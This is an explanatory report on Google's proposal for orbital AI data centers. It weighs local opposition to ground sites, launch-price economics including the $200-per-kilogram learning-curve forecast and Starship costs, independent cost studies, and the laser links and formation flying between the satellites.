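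In May, a judge halted construction of a Google data center in Pine Island, Minnesota, that the city had approved. The developer, Ryan Companies, had expected to start building the $1 billion project on a 485-acre site in July 2026, according to ENR's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit, had sued over the environmental review. It argued that Google had failed to disclose basic facts, including the project's size and expected water and energy use.

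Google had been much more open about the power it would add to the local grid: 1,400 megawatts of wind, 200 of solar and 300 of battery storage. How much power the data center would draw can't be worked out from those figures.

The two sides settled in late October. Under the terms reported in MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026), the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency will supervise a new assessment, the first time a state agency has done so for a data center in the state. Google and Ryan cannot build until both the agency and the city approve a plan to limit the harm. The city's earlier approvals still stand, so Google keeps its site despite the delay.

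Google got further in Hermantown, near Duluth and also in Minnesota, but the fight was just as bitter. According to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases*, the first environmental review called the project "light industrial development", while internal city messages showed that officials expected a very large data center. The center is suing over that review, so this is one side's account. Google's involvement became public only in March 2026, along with an agreement to help fund 300 megawatts of wind power and 400 megawatts of batteries, MPR News (2026) reported. In April a residents' group sued the city for changing its long-term development plan.

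On October 26 opponents chanted outside the council chambers for two hours, and the council called off its vote. It met again on October 30, let in only 85 people, and approved the 1.7-million-square-foot project unanimously just before midnight. By then Google had made several concessions, which MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026) sets out:

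- It cut the number of buildings from four to three and capped their height at 33 feet.
- It dropped a request for up to $80 million in property tax breaks.
- It agreed to monitor nearby private wells.

Under a separate $210 million agreement, the city has protection if Google abandons the site. Three lawsuits were still pending after the vote.

The Michigan project had the easiest path of the four. In March 2026 Google and the utility DTE announced a one-gigawatt data center, possibly on a site in Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport. It would come with 2.7 gigawatts of new solar power, storage and demand flexibility, according to Planet Detroit (2026). Most of the land was already zoned for light industry, which includes data processing, so Google did not need a rezoning vote. CBS News' *Google confirmed as company behind Van Buren Township data center plan* reports that DTE promised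 Google would pay the full cost of its power.

Google had also agreed to a contested case before the state's utility regulator, in which outside parties can challenge the power contracts. In *AG Nessel on Newly Announced Google Data Center Proposal* (2026), Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel promised to closely scrutinize the effect on other customers. DTE had taken a faster route for an earlier data center in Saline Township, and Nessel said Google had "obviously learned a lesson" from that project.

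Residents still objected, and at a May meeting about the site's electrical switching station, many feared noise, lower property values and the compulsory purchase of land for power lines. The data center would use 2 to 3.6 million gallons of water a day and fill in 10 acres of wetland, according to Planet Detroit (2026). On October 1 county commissioners overrode the county executive's veto to grant Google a tax incentive (Kast and Oldani, 2026, *Wayne County commissioners override veto to approve Google data center tax incentives*). Two weeks later, seven months after the announcement, the township's planning commission approved the site plan. House (2026), in *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*, calls that the last major permitting hurdle.

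Google lost one of these four sites outright, at the only stage where a council could simply refuse. The Michigan case suggests that it helps to choose land with suitable zoning, name the company early and accept public scrutiny of the power contract, though one project is not enough to tell which of these mattered most.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

Opposition to data centers is growing nationally. Construction setbacks in the first three months of 2026 exceeded those in all of 2025, according to a report covered in *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026).

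In the midterm elections, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, according to a CNBC story quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents won 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain large developments. Across all the measures, 77% of voters went against data centers, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

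Mahoney writes that in every other contest voters either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. That goes too far. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the results for the election site Ballotpedia, and they fall into these groups:

| What opponents won | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centers only | 12 |
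| Six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Other binding limits, such as a public vote on large projects | 5 |
| Defeat of rezonings and other binding steps in favor of data centers | 6 |
| Non-binding questions | 9 |

Only half of the 40 wins were bans or moratoriums, and nearly a quarter had no legal force. CNBC described all 41 as proposed restrictions, which is slightly inaccurate because 13 would have favored or expressed support for data centers.

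The partial bans may still matter a great deal for AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the measures and that four of its cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Google's Michigan project is 40 times that size. Trapnell also cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so opposition was probably not limited to the towns that voted.

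For now, companies can build elsewhere. None of the 41 votes took place in Indiana, Michigan or Minnesota. Within a week of the election, Google was pressing ahead with a $17 billion campus in Wyoming, where it promised to cover its own power needs and to cool the chips with air to save water (Udinmwen (2026), in *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project*).

### Google's stated reasons for going to orbit

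Google's published case for Suncatcher is mainly about energy. Its other argument is that computing in orbit would spare resources on Earth. This overlaps with the concerns of residents in Indianapolis and Michigan about water and land, but it does not mean that local opposition led Google to pursue orbital data centers.

Journalists have made that connection themselves. McLaughlin wrote in May that AI developers had become interested in space because they had "run into obstacles" on the ground, but Google's statement in the same article gave no reason for the project. In October, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026) presented growing opposition to data centers as context for the test flight, again without attributing the link to Google. Bisnow attributed the industry's interest in space to uninterrupted solar power.

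Google began testing its chips for use in space in February 2025, according to New York Times reporting that Maxwell cites, seven months before it gave up the Indianapolis site. This timing is weak evidence that local opposition was not the original motive. Opposition could still have become a reason to continue, because a company that expects more towns to ban large data centers has more to gain from an alternative.

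### How much orbit could help

Satellites do not need rezoning or a grid connection, but they must be launched into orbit. A Starlink satellite weighs about 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power, the ratio that Google's researchers use in their launch-price calculation. At that ratio, satellites with one gigawatt of solar power would weigh 20,500 tonnes and require about 100 launches of 200 tonnes each.

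That is the top of Starship's planned range, and the weight does not include AI chips or the larger radiators they need. Turyshev's estimate of 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt that reaches the chips is a better guide to a working data center, and it gives 170 to 295 launches.

All of that would replace roughly one site on the ground. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) puts the largest one operating in September, SpaceX's own Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts. Matching it in orbit would take about 97 launches on the Starlink ratio and at least 160 on Turyshev's. Amazon's order for 120 New Glenn flights, which is very large for the launch business, could lift 5,400 tonnes, or only about 260 megawatts even on the Starlink ratio.

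The launches would also have to continue because Google expects a satellite to last about five years. A one-gigawatt fleet would need at least 20 replacement launches a year on the most favorable assumptions. Data centers on the ground need new chips too, but they keep their buildings and grid connections.

Orbital data centers would also come too late to help with the current disputes. Google's researchers do not expect launch prices to fall far enough until the mid-2030s. The Michigan project cleared its main permits in seven months, and even a power line that takes several years would probably be ready before orbital data centers.

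One cheaper way to ease the strain on the grid is flexible demand, in which a data center uses less power when the grid is under the most stress, for example by postponing training runs or moving work to another region. Utilities have to build for the highest demand of the year, so cutting use during the few hours of peak demand can make room for a large new customer with fewer new power plants. If a one-gigawatt site cut its load by a quarter during those hours, the grid would need 250 megawatts less capacity. Putting 250 megawatts in orbit would take at least 26 Starship launches. Google plans some flexibility at both the Hermantown and Michigan sites. The main drawback is that expensive chips sit idle or run slowly for part of the year.

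Companies can also avoid waiting for a full grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but this may worsen local opposition. In Memphis, where xAI installed turbines for its data center, Black-led community groups challenged the pollution and the lack of public oversight. Mahoney traces much of the current national opposition to that fight.

Local opposition is therefore a better reason to put data centers in orbit than grid limits are, because changing how a data center gets its power will not satisfy people who do not want the building at all. But companies can usually look for another town, which is much cheaper. The case for orbit would become stronger if bans spread from cities to whole states, or if suitable sites ran out.

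Orbital projects also need permission and attract objections. According to Bisnow, NASA filed objections with federal regulators in May 2026 to Blue Origin's plan for 51,600 computing satellites because it was worried about interference with crewed spaceflight and scientific satellites. Launch sites could also face local opposition, and SpaceX says it will need many more of them to reach its goal of thousands of Starship launches a year, as McLaughlin reports.

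## Google's $200-per-kilogram calculation and the role of Starship

After the chips, launch is the biggest expense of an orbital data center. In Google's November 2025 paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that if the launch price fell to $200 per kilogram, putting a kilowatt of solar power into orbit would cost about as much per year of use as buying a kilowatt of electricity for an American data center. They estimate that reaching that price by about 2035 would take an average of 180 Starship launches a year.

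The comparison covers only launch and electricity costs, not the cost of building the satellites. The researchers acknowledge this and write that they did not intend a comprehensive economic study.

### Launched power price

The paper's main measure is the launched power price, which is what a customer spends on launch for each kilowatt of a satellite's solar power and each year of its life:

*launched power price = mass × launch price ÷ (power × life)*

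The main example is the Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kilograms. SpaceX has not published the satellite's power output, so the researchers estimated it from the solar panels, which cover about 105 square meters. If solar cells with 22% efficiency fill 90% of that area, they produce about 28 kilowatts in full sunlight, which delivers 1.361 kilowatts per square meter. The researchers assume the satellite lasts five years.

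At $3,600 per kilogram, the Falcon 9 price in the paper, launching one satellite costs 575 × $3,600, or $2.07 million. The satellite supplies 28 kilowatts for five years, so the launched power price is $2.07 million divided by 140, or about $14,800 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, it is about $820. The paper's own figures, $14,700 and $810, differ slightly because of rounding. The researchers did the same for three other communications satellites:

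| Satellite | Mass per kilowatt | Life | Price per kW per year at $3,600/kg | At $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 20.5 kg | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 37 kg | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| OneWeb | 188 kg | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Iridium | 430 kg | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |

American data centers pay 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, and they buy 1.09 to 1.4 kilowatt-hours for each one the computers use because cooling and other equipment also need power. Their electricity therefore costs $570 to $3,000 a year for each kilowatt the computers use. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the yearly launch cost per kilowatt would be near the bottom of this range for a Starlink v2 mini and far above it for OneWeb and Iridium satellites. Those two are poor models for a data center because their designers had no reason to maximize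 power per kilogram.

Solving the formula for launch price gives the point at which a Starlink v2 mini breaks even with electricity on the ground, about $140 per kilogram where electricity is cheapest and about $730 where it is most expensive. The $200 figure is therefore a convenient round number rather than a sharp threshold. The researchers chose it partly because SpaceX and others often cite it as the price below which launch might stop being the main obstacle to ambitious space projects.

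### The learning-curve forecast

To forecast when launch might become that cheap, the researchers used a learning curve. In many industries, the price falls by a roughly constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total amount ever produced doubles. The learning rate for solar panels has stayed at about 20% for more than 40 years.

For SpaceX, the researchers counted the total mass it had launched. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, cost customers at least $30,000 per kilogram after adjusting for inflation. By the time the much larger Falcon Heavy arrived, the company had launched about 400 tonnes and its lowest price was about $1,800. Google's researchers calculate a learning rate of about 20% from this history and extend it into the future, starting from Falcon Heavy:

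*price = 1,800 × (M ÷ 400)^log₂(0.8)*

M is the total mass launched, in tonnes. The exponent is about −0.322, so the price falls by 20% each time M doubles.

Each doubling of the mass launched cuts the price by 20%, so it takes about 9.85 doublings to bring the price from $1,800 to $200, a ninth of where it started. That multiplies the starting 400 tonnes by about 920, to 368,000 tonnes, which the paper rounds to 370,000. At 200 tonnes per flight, Starship would need about 1,800 flights to launch that much, or 180 a year for ten years.

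If SpaceX fell 72% short and launched 104,000 tonnes, which would take about 520 flights, the same formula would give $300 per kilogram. At that price, the launched power price of a Starlink v2 mini would be about $1,200, still well within the range for electricity on the ground.

At the prices along the curve, customers would pay about $108 billion to launch the first 370,000 tonnes, or roughly $290 per kilogram on average, before the price reached $200 per kilogram. The researchers consider such growth unlikely unless companies other than SpaceX launch very large fleets, and they suggest that AI in space could create the demand. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, 370,000 tonnes of computing satellites would provide about nine gigawatts. Orbital data centers might therefore have to become a large business while launch still cost more than $200 per kilogram.

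### The starting point and the jump to a new rocket

The researchers point out that the result depends heavily on where the curve starts. They start at Falcon Heavy's $1,800, but elsewhere in the paper they use Falcon 9's $3,600 as the current price. If the curve started at $3,600 and 400 tonnes, reaching $200 would take 3.2 million tonnes, or nearly 16,000 Starship flights.

The result also depends heavily on the learning rate. The researchers found rates between 18% and 24% when they interpreted SpaceX's price history in other ways. With the original starting point, the price would fall to $200 per kilogram after about 103,000 tonnes at a 24% rate, or about 860,000 tonnes at 18%.

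SpaceX's prices since Falcon Heavy do not fit the curve well. The company has more than 11,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, as Boyle reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (2026). Even if each weighed only 260 kilograms, like the first version, together they would weigh about 2,900 tonnes. With the original 400 tonnes added, the formula gives a price of about $900 per kilogram. A customer who filled a Falcon 9 in 2026 still paid about $3,400 per kilogram. SpaceX's own costs may well have followed the curve, but the company did not pass the savings on to customers.

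The price history also consists mostly of sudden drops. Prices fell sharply with the introduction of Falcon 9 and again with Falcon Heavy, and the 20% rate comes from drawing a smooth curve through these drops. A longer history looks even less smooth. A commentary, *The $200/kg Threshold*, cites a NASA review in which launch costs fell steeply at first, barely moved from the 1970s until about 2000, and then dropped again with Falcon.

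The same review puts the Saturn V, the expendable rocket of the Apollo program, at about $5,200 per kilogram in 2018 dollars, and the partly reusable Space Shuttle at about $61,700. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the Shuttle also carried crews and brought cargo home, but it shows that a reusable rocket can be very expensive if it needs a large workforce and extensive repairs between flights.

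For these reasons, the learning curve is weak evidence about the price in 2035. Google's researchers doubt that launch prices can fall to $200 per kilogram without a rocket like Starship, because Falcon rockets don't have enough room for the cargo. The price therefore depends mostly on how cheaply SpaceX can build, fly and reuse Starship.

### What Starship could cost SpaceX

The researchers' second method addresses this directly. They estimated SpaceX's cost per flight from the published plans for Starship 4, a future version with a 200-tonne payload, and borrowed failure rates and refurbishment costs from Falcon 9. Forethought made a similar estimate in May 2026, assuming that a Starship costs $90 million to build and that a fully reusable one carries 150 tonnes. The two sets of results, in cost to SpaceX per kilogram, are fairly close:

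| Use of the rocket | Google | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage reused | $460 | $475 |
| Booster flies ten times, upper stage once | not estimated | $228 |
| Both stages fly ten times | $60 | $93 |
| Both fly 25 times | not estimated | $51 |
| Both fly 50 times | not estimated | $32 |
| Both fly 100 times | $15 | $19 |

Most of the saving comes from the first ten flights. Further reuse helps less because fuel and operations make up a growing share of the cost. Google's researchers put fuel alone at about $8 per kilogram. They assume that refurbishment costs about 1% of the vehicle's value per flight, as with Falcon 9. If refurbishment cost 15% instead, the $15 in the last row would rise to $38.

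The upper stage is the hardest part of Starship to reuse because it has to survive re-entry from orbit, when its underside gets hotter than 1,400°C. A Falcon 9 booster never reaches orbital speed, so basing Starship's refurbishment costs on Falcon 9's is optimistic, at least for the first few years.

### Why Google would pay more than SpaceX

Google would pay SpaceX's price, and SpaceX has little competition to keep that price close to its costs. The researchers use 75% as the highest estimate of SpaceX's current profit margin. At that margin, SpaceX would charge four times its cost, so Google's cost estimate of $60 per kilogram becomes a price of $240, and Forethought's $93 becomes about $370. To charge $200 at the same margin, SpaceX would need a cost of $50, which in Forethought's model requires flying both stages about 25 times. The most-reused Falcon booster has been reused 33 times,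 but about 15 is more typical.

At the same margin, a Falcon 9 launch priced at $3,600 per kilogram would cost SpaceX about $900 per kilogram. That is close to the investment firm ARK Invest's estimate of $1,000, which is for what SpaceX spends and not a price that Google could get.

SpaceX has a considerable advantage over Google in orbital computing. If each stage of Starship flew ten times, SpaceX could launch its own data centers for about $93 per kilogram, while Google might still pay $370. The advantage would shrink if Blue Origin or another company offered a comparable rocket. Google's researchers expect competition to reduce SpaceX's margins, but Forethought thinks that the closest rivals are three to five years behind.

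### Computing satellites are heavier, and someone has to build them

Google's use of a Starlink satellite to represent a computing satellite favors orbit, because Starlink satellites lack AI chips and the large radiators they need. Google's figure also counts all the power the solar panels produce when new, while the figure for the ground counts only power that reaches the computers.

Turyshev avoids both problems by estimating the mass per kilowatt delivered to the chips at the end of the satellite's life, which he puts at 34 to 59 kilograms. With a launch price of $200 per kilogram and a five-year life, the launched power price is $1,360 to $2,360 per kilowatt per year. This is still within the range for electricity on the ground, but above the $810 in Google's paper. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, matching $810 would require a launch price of about $100 per kilogram.

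Interest makes the comparison somewhat worse for orbital data centers, because customers pay for a launch before the satellite produces anything but pay for electricity as they use it. If Google had to earn 8% a year on the money it spent on launch, the $820 for a Starlink v2 mini would become about $1,030.

The largest omission is the cost of building the satellite. Google's researchers excluded buildings and infrastructure from both sides of the comparison because they considered them separate from power. But a satellite's solar panels and batteries are its power supply, and a utility's price per kilowatt-hour already includes the cost of its power plants.

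Turyshev includes the construction cost with this condition:

*(launch price + build cost) × mass per kilowatt + links to the ground + operations ≤ cost of a data center on the ground*

This comparison of ground and orbital data centers excludes chips because both need them. A data center on the ground costs between $10,000 and $40,000 per kilowatt for its buildings, electrical equipment and cooling. To match that, a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt could cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch, before any spending on communications or operations. If launch cost $200 per kilogram, $50 to $800 per kilogram would remain for everything else.

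This test is too strict in one respect, because it omits the electricity bill that orbit avoids, which Turyshev considers separately. Five years of electricity at Google's figures would add $2,850 to $15,000 per kilowatt to the cost of the ground option and raise the allowance to roughly $320 to $1,375 per kilogram. But a building and its grid connection last much longer than a satellite, and Forethought spreads their cost over 20 years, four times the satellites' working life. This longer lifespan favors the ground, and it probably outweighs the omitted electricity bill wherever power is cheap.

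### Independent cost studies

Forethought's model is the most favorable of the independent studies, and also the most detailed. It gives the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, with $25.6 billion of chips and other computing hardware in every case. Subtracting that amount shows how much the choice of location matters:

| Option | Total | Total without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
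| Ground, grid power | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, on-site solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, off-grid power with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

The improvement in the last two rows comes partly from cheaper launches and partly from lighter hardware, which Forethought assumes weighs 17% less in the $100 case and 54% less in the $50 case.

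Forethought's model has no case for $200 per kilogram, but linear interpolation between its first two orbital cases gives a cost of about $44 billion, more than any of the ground options. Orbit would break even at a launch price between $120 and $185, depending on the ground option. When Forethought compares only the cost of power, as Google did, orbit matches off-grid solar at about $250. Google's $200 therefore looks low enough for orbit to compete on power, but too high for it to compete on the full cost of a data center.

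To account for failed chips that cannot be replaced in orbit, Forethought assumes that 9% of computing capacity fails each year and adds 38% to the cost of launch and all other hardware. It still expects orbital data centers to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, somewhat later than Musk has predicted but well before Google's forecast of the mid-2030s.

The difference arises partly because SpaceX charges customers more than a launch costs it. Forethought bases its $100 case on flying each Starship about ten times, which brings SpaceX's cost to about $93. That case applies to SpaceX, or to a customer who gets launches at cost. With a 75% margin, a $100 price would require a cost of $25, which on Forethought's figures means flying both stages between 50 and 100 times. Google's later date is therefore more realistic for Google.

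Analysts who start from current prices find that data centers cost much more in orbit than on the ground. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) puts the cost before chips at about $75 per watt in orbit, about 4.5 times the $17 on the ground, mostly because of launch costs. BCG (2026), the consultancy, says orbital data centers would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground.

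These two estimates may agree better than they seem. Adding Forethought's figure for computing hardware, $25.60 per watt, to both sides of the Futurum Group's comparison makes orbit about 2.4 times as expensive, just below BCG's range. Expensive chips shrink the percentage gap, but orbit still costs $58 more per watt. This weakens the Futurum Group's more optimistic argument that orbit is getting closer to competitive because new AI systems may cost $100 per watt. That figure appears to include the chips, which an orbital data center would need too.

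BCG expects orbital data centers to become technically feasible at scale within five to ten years, but thinks they are unlikely to compete on cost. Bain & Company, another consultancy, thinks they could start scaling up in the early 2030s. Both forecasts are inconclusive because small changes in the assumed launch price and satellite weight can reverse the result.

Turyshev adds the cost of satellite failures, which simple totals tend to miss. If a satellite has a 10% chance of failing permanently in any year, the average cost of the computing it delivers over five years rises by 27%. With a 20% chance, it rises by 58%. Chips in orbit also fall behind newer ones on the ground. If the best chips get 20% more efficient each year and 10% of satellites fail, the cost relative to the newest hardware nearly doubles. Chips on the ground also become obsolete, but operators can replace them in the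 same building.

*Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a study with funding from the European Space Agency, concludes that orbital data centers are technically feasible today but not yet competitive on cost. It also calls for a comprehensive comparison that includes the full cost of ownership and service revenue. Forethought's model comes closest to this, but it relies on lightweight radiators and servers that nobody has flown at this scale.

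### Starship in late 2026

Starship made more progress in the second half of 2026 than in any earlier period, but it was still a test vehicle in early December. SpaceX had flown it 11 times before 2026 without putting it into orbit. The 12th flight, the first of the current Block 3 version, led to an investigation by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches. The agency had closed the investigation by mid-July, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026).

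On July 24, Starship's 13th flight carried 20 of the new Starlink V3 satellites (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*). The flight was suborbital, so the satellites burned up in the atmosphere after a series of tests. Both stages came down in the sea. Some of the booster's engines failed to relight as planned (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*).

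Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early on the way up. SpaceX continued the flight and released 26 working satellites, but ended it after about three hours instead of the planned ten.

The November 13 flight mattered most for the cost forecasts. After 22.5 hours in space, the upper stage returned to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it, according to Boyle in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (2026). No upper stage had been caught this way before. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026) reports that SpaceX had meant to catch both stages, but a fuel-system alarm diverted the booster into the Gulf of Mexico.

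By early 2026 SpaceX had flown one booster a second time, but it had not reflown an upper stage by early December. Engineers were still studying how well the heat shield had held up in November. If the shield needs extensive repairs after every flight, the cost could stay closer to the $228 in Forethought's table than to the $93.

The next flight will use a different upper stage. It will carry another 26 Starlink satellites no earlier than December 16, according to 林 (2026), in *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*. Lausson (2026) notes in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* that this would be 33 days after the previous launch, the shortest gap so far. A flight every 33 days amounts to 11 a year, while Google's forecast requires one every two days.

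Starship's payload is also uncertain. Google assumes 200 tonnes per flight, which SpaceX promises for a later version. At 150 tonnes per flight, launching 370,000 tonnes would take nearly 2,500 flights. The 2026 flights probably carried much less than 150 tonnes, since 26 satellites would have to weigh 5.8 tonnes each to reach that total, ten times as much as a Starlink v2 mini. SpaceX also released them only about 270 kilometers up, and a rocket can carry less to Google's higher, near-polar orbit.

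These flights carried only SpaceX's own satellites, so outside customers were still buying Falcon launches. Even the lowest current figure, Forethought's $1,500 per kilogram, is 7.5 times Google's target.

Whether Starship can reach $200 per kilogram by 2035 depends on how fast SpaceX adds flights. If the December launch goes ahead, Starship will have flown five times in 2026, and the number of flights per year would then have to grow by about 75% annually to reach a total of 1,800 by the end of 2035. Falcon launches grew by about 46% a year, from roughly 25 in 2020 to roughly 165 in 2025. If Starship matched that growth rate and carried 200 tonnes on each flight, it would complete about 460 flights by the end of 2035, and Google's formula would give a price of about $310 per kilogram.

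Musk wrote in September that Starship was two to three years away from hourly flights, which would be far more than Google's average of 180 a year. Regulators would first have to approve the increase. As of May 2026, FAA approvals allowed 145 Starship launches a year across all sites, fewer than Google's average and far fewer than the roughly 770 SpaceX would need in 2035 if it increased its launch rate gradually and still reached the full 1,800.

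## How Google would link the satellites and fly them in formation

Google wants chips on different satellites to work together as they do in a data center. That would take laser links about a hundred times faster than the best commercial ones, so Google proposes to fly the satellites only a few hundred meters apart. Training large models depends heavily on such fast links, much more than answering users' questions does.

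### Why training needs fast links

Engineers train a large model by dividing each batch of text among many groups of chips, with a copy of the model in every group. Each group calculates how its share of the text should change the model's parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The groups must then average their results before starting the next batch, so that all the copies stay identical.

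In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, the computer scientist van Berkel (2026) considers a model with a trillion parameters. Each batch contains about a million tokens (words or parts of words), and averaging the results sends about 12 terabytes across the network. By van Berkel's figures, a one-gigawatt data center with 8,000 racks of chips would finish the arithmetic for a batch in about 3 milliseconds, so a slow network would leave the chips idle most of the time.

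In Google's data centers, a custom optical network gives each TPU hundreds of gigabits per second (Gbps). Commercial laser links between satellites carry between 1 and 100 Gbps, and all the chips on a satellite would have to share that. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want about 10 terabits per second (Tbps), or 10,000 Gbps, on each link, which is still only enough for 20 chips sending 500 Gbps each.

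### Why the satellites have to be close

Ordinary data center equipment can already reach these speeds over optical fiber. It sends many colors of infrared light at once, each carrying its own stream of data. With 24 colors at 400 Gbps each, one beam carries 9.6 Tbps. But this equipment needs much more light than a satellite receiver usually gets. Each color needs about 10 microwatts, so 24 need about 240 microwatts, while long-range satellite links typically deliver about one microwatt in total.

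Google's researchers calculate the received power with a standard formula:

*received power = P × G₁ × G₂ × (λ ÷ 4πd)² × L*

P is the power of the transmitting laser, here 5 watts. G₁ and G₂ are the gains of the two telescopes, which measure how strongly they concentrate light in one direction. A telescope 10 centimeters wide has a gain of about 32 billion. The wavelength λ is 1.55 micrometers, d is the distance, and L covers other losses, which the researchers assume total half the light.

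At 5,000 kilometers, the squared term is about 6.1 × 10⁻²⁸, and the received power is:

*5 W × (3.24 × 10¹⁰)² × 6.1 × 10⁻²⁸ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 microwatts*

That is far too little for 24 colors. The beam has spread to a radius of at least 95 meters by then, and the receiving telescope catches only a tiny part of it. A distance of 300 kilometers is about 17 times shorter, so the received power is 278 times higher, or 0.44 milliwatts. That is almost twice the required 0.24 milliwatts, which leaves some margin for imperfect aim.

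A 10 Tbps link could work over 300 kilometers. Google wants the satellites much closer together, partly to reduce the delay as light travels between them and partly because short distances leave room for several beams side by side. Beals puts the eventual requirement at "tens of terabits per second", more than one beam can carry.

Over a few kilometers a laser beam hardly spreads, so a smaller telescope can catch nearly all of it. The longest distance that suits a beam of radius *a* at each telescope is about πa² ÷ λ. A radius of 5 centimeters gives 5 kilometers, and halving the radius cuts the distance to a quarter. The same 10-centimeter opening can therefore hold different numbers of telescopes:

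| Distance between satellites | Telescopes in the opening | Total at 9.6 Tbps per beam |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1, 10 cm wide | 9.6 Tbps |
| 1.25 km | 4, 5 cm wide | 38 Tbps |
| 0.32 km | 16, 2.5 cm wide | 154 Tbps |

These are best cases that assume perfect optics and steady aim. The aim looks manageable. The beam must stay within about 5 millimeters of its target over 5 kilometers, an accuracy of one microradian, which commercial satellite terminals already achieve over thousands of kilometers.

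### The bench test

Google has built one link on a laboratory bench. Using off-the-shelf parts and one pair of transceivers, it sent 800 Gbps in each direction through a short stretch of air. That is eight times as fast as a Starlink laser, but a twelfth of the planned 9.6 Tbps. The test shows that data center equipment can work without a fiber, but it did not cover the parts of the design that are specific to satellites:

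- finding and tracking another satellite while both move and vibrate
- running 24 colors through one telescope over hundreds of meters
- keeping parallel beams from interfering with one another
- operating for years in a vacuum, with large changes in temperature

A realistic test needs two satellites in orbit, which Google planned to have by early 2027.

*World's First Successful 2 Tbit/s Free-Space Optical Communication Using Small Optical Terminals* (2025) reports that Japan's communications research institute, NICT, sent 2 Tbps through 7.4 kilometers of turbulent city air. The signal used five colors of light, each carrying 400 Gbps, the same speed per color as in Google's design. The terminals weighed 13 and 28 kilograms, and their telescopes were only 3 and 9 centimeters wide. Both terminals were stationary, however, and the institute expects satellite links of several terabits per second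 to take up to ten years.

Radio might also work over such short distances. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) cites a ground test that reached 221 Gbps over 500 meters. A radio beam is wider than a laser beam and easier to aim, but Google would need more than 40 such radio links to match the data rate of one of its planned laser beams.

### Eighty-one satellites in one square kilometer or so

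In Google's example, 81 satellites form a grid in the plane of their orbit, 650 kilometers up. The grid is two kilometers long in the direction of travel and one kilometer tall, and the distance between neighbors varies from roughly 100 to 200 meters.

The satellites do not need constant thrust to stay together, because each follows its own orbit and all the orbits take the same time, about 98 minutes. That time depends only on the length of an orbit's longest diameter, so the orbits can differ slightly in shape and still take the same time.

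The central satellite follows a circular orbit. A satellite at the edge follows a very slightly stretched one, which takes it up to 500 meters above the center and then as far below. It speeds up and gets ahead when it is low, then slows down and falls behind when it is high. Seen from the center, it traces an ellipse twice as long as it is tall, once per orbit. After half an orbit, every satellite is on the opposite side of the center. Because the grid is symmetric, the formation repeats its shape twice per orbit.

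A small error in altitude can quickly put a satellite out of position. A satellite whose average altitude is one meter too low gains about 9 meters on its neighbors with every orbit. It completes almost 15 orbits a day, so after a day it would be nearly 140 meters out of place, more than the smallest gap in the formation.

The Earth's shape causes a slower drift. The bulge at the equator, which keeps the orbit turned toward the Sun, pulls a little differently on satellites in different parts of the group and gradually distorts the formation. The researchers found they could remove most of this effect in advance by changing the proportions of the ellipses from 2:1 to 2:1.0037. Correcting the rest would require a speed change of less than 3 meters per second over a year for a satellite one kilometer from the center. Air resistance can also pull the group apart if it slows some satellites more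 than others.

Google proposes to make these corrections with software that simulates the whole formation and learns which thruster firings keep it in shape. Any force missing from the simulation would cause unexpected drift, and correcting it would use extra propellant. The researchers' results so far come from simulations of a formation they describe as much tighter than any existing satellite constellation.

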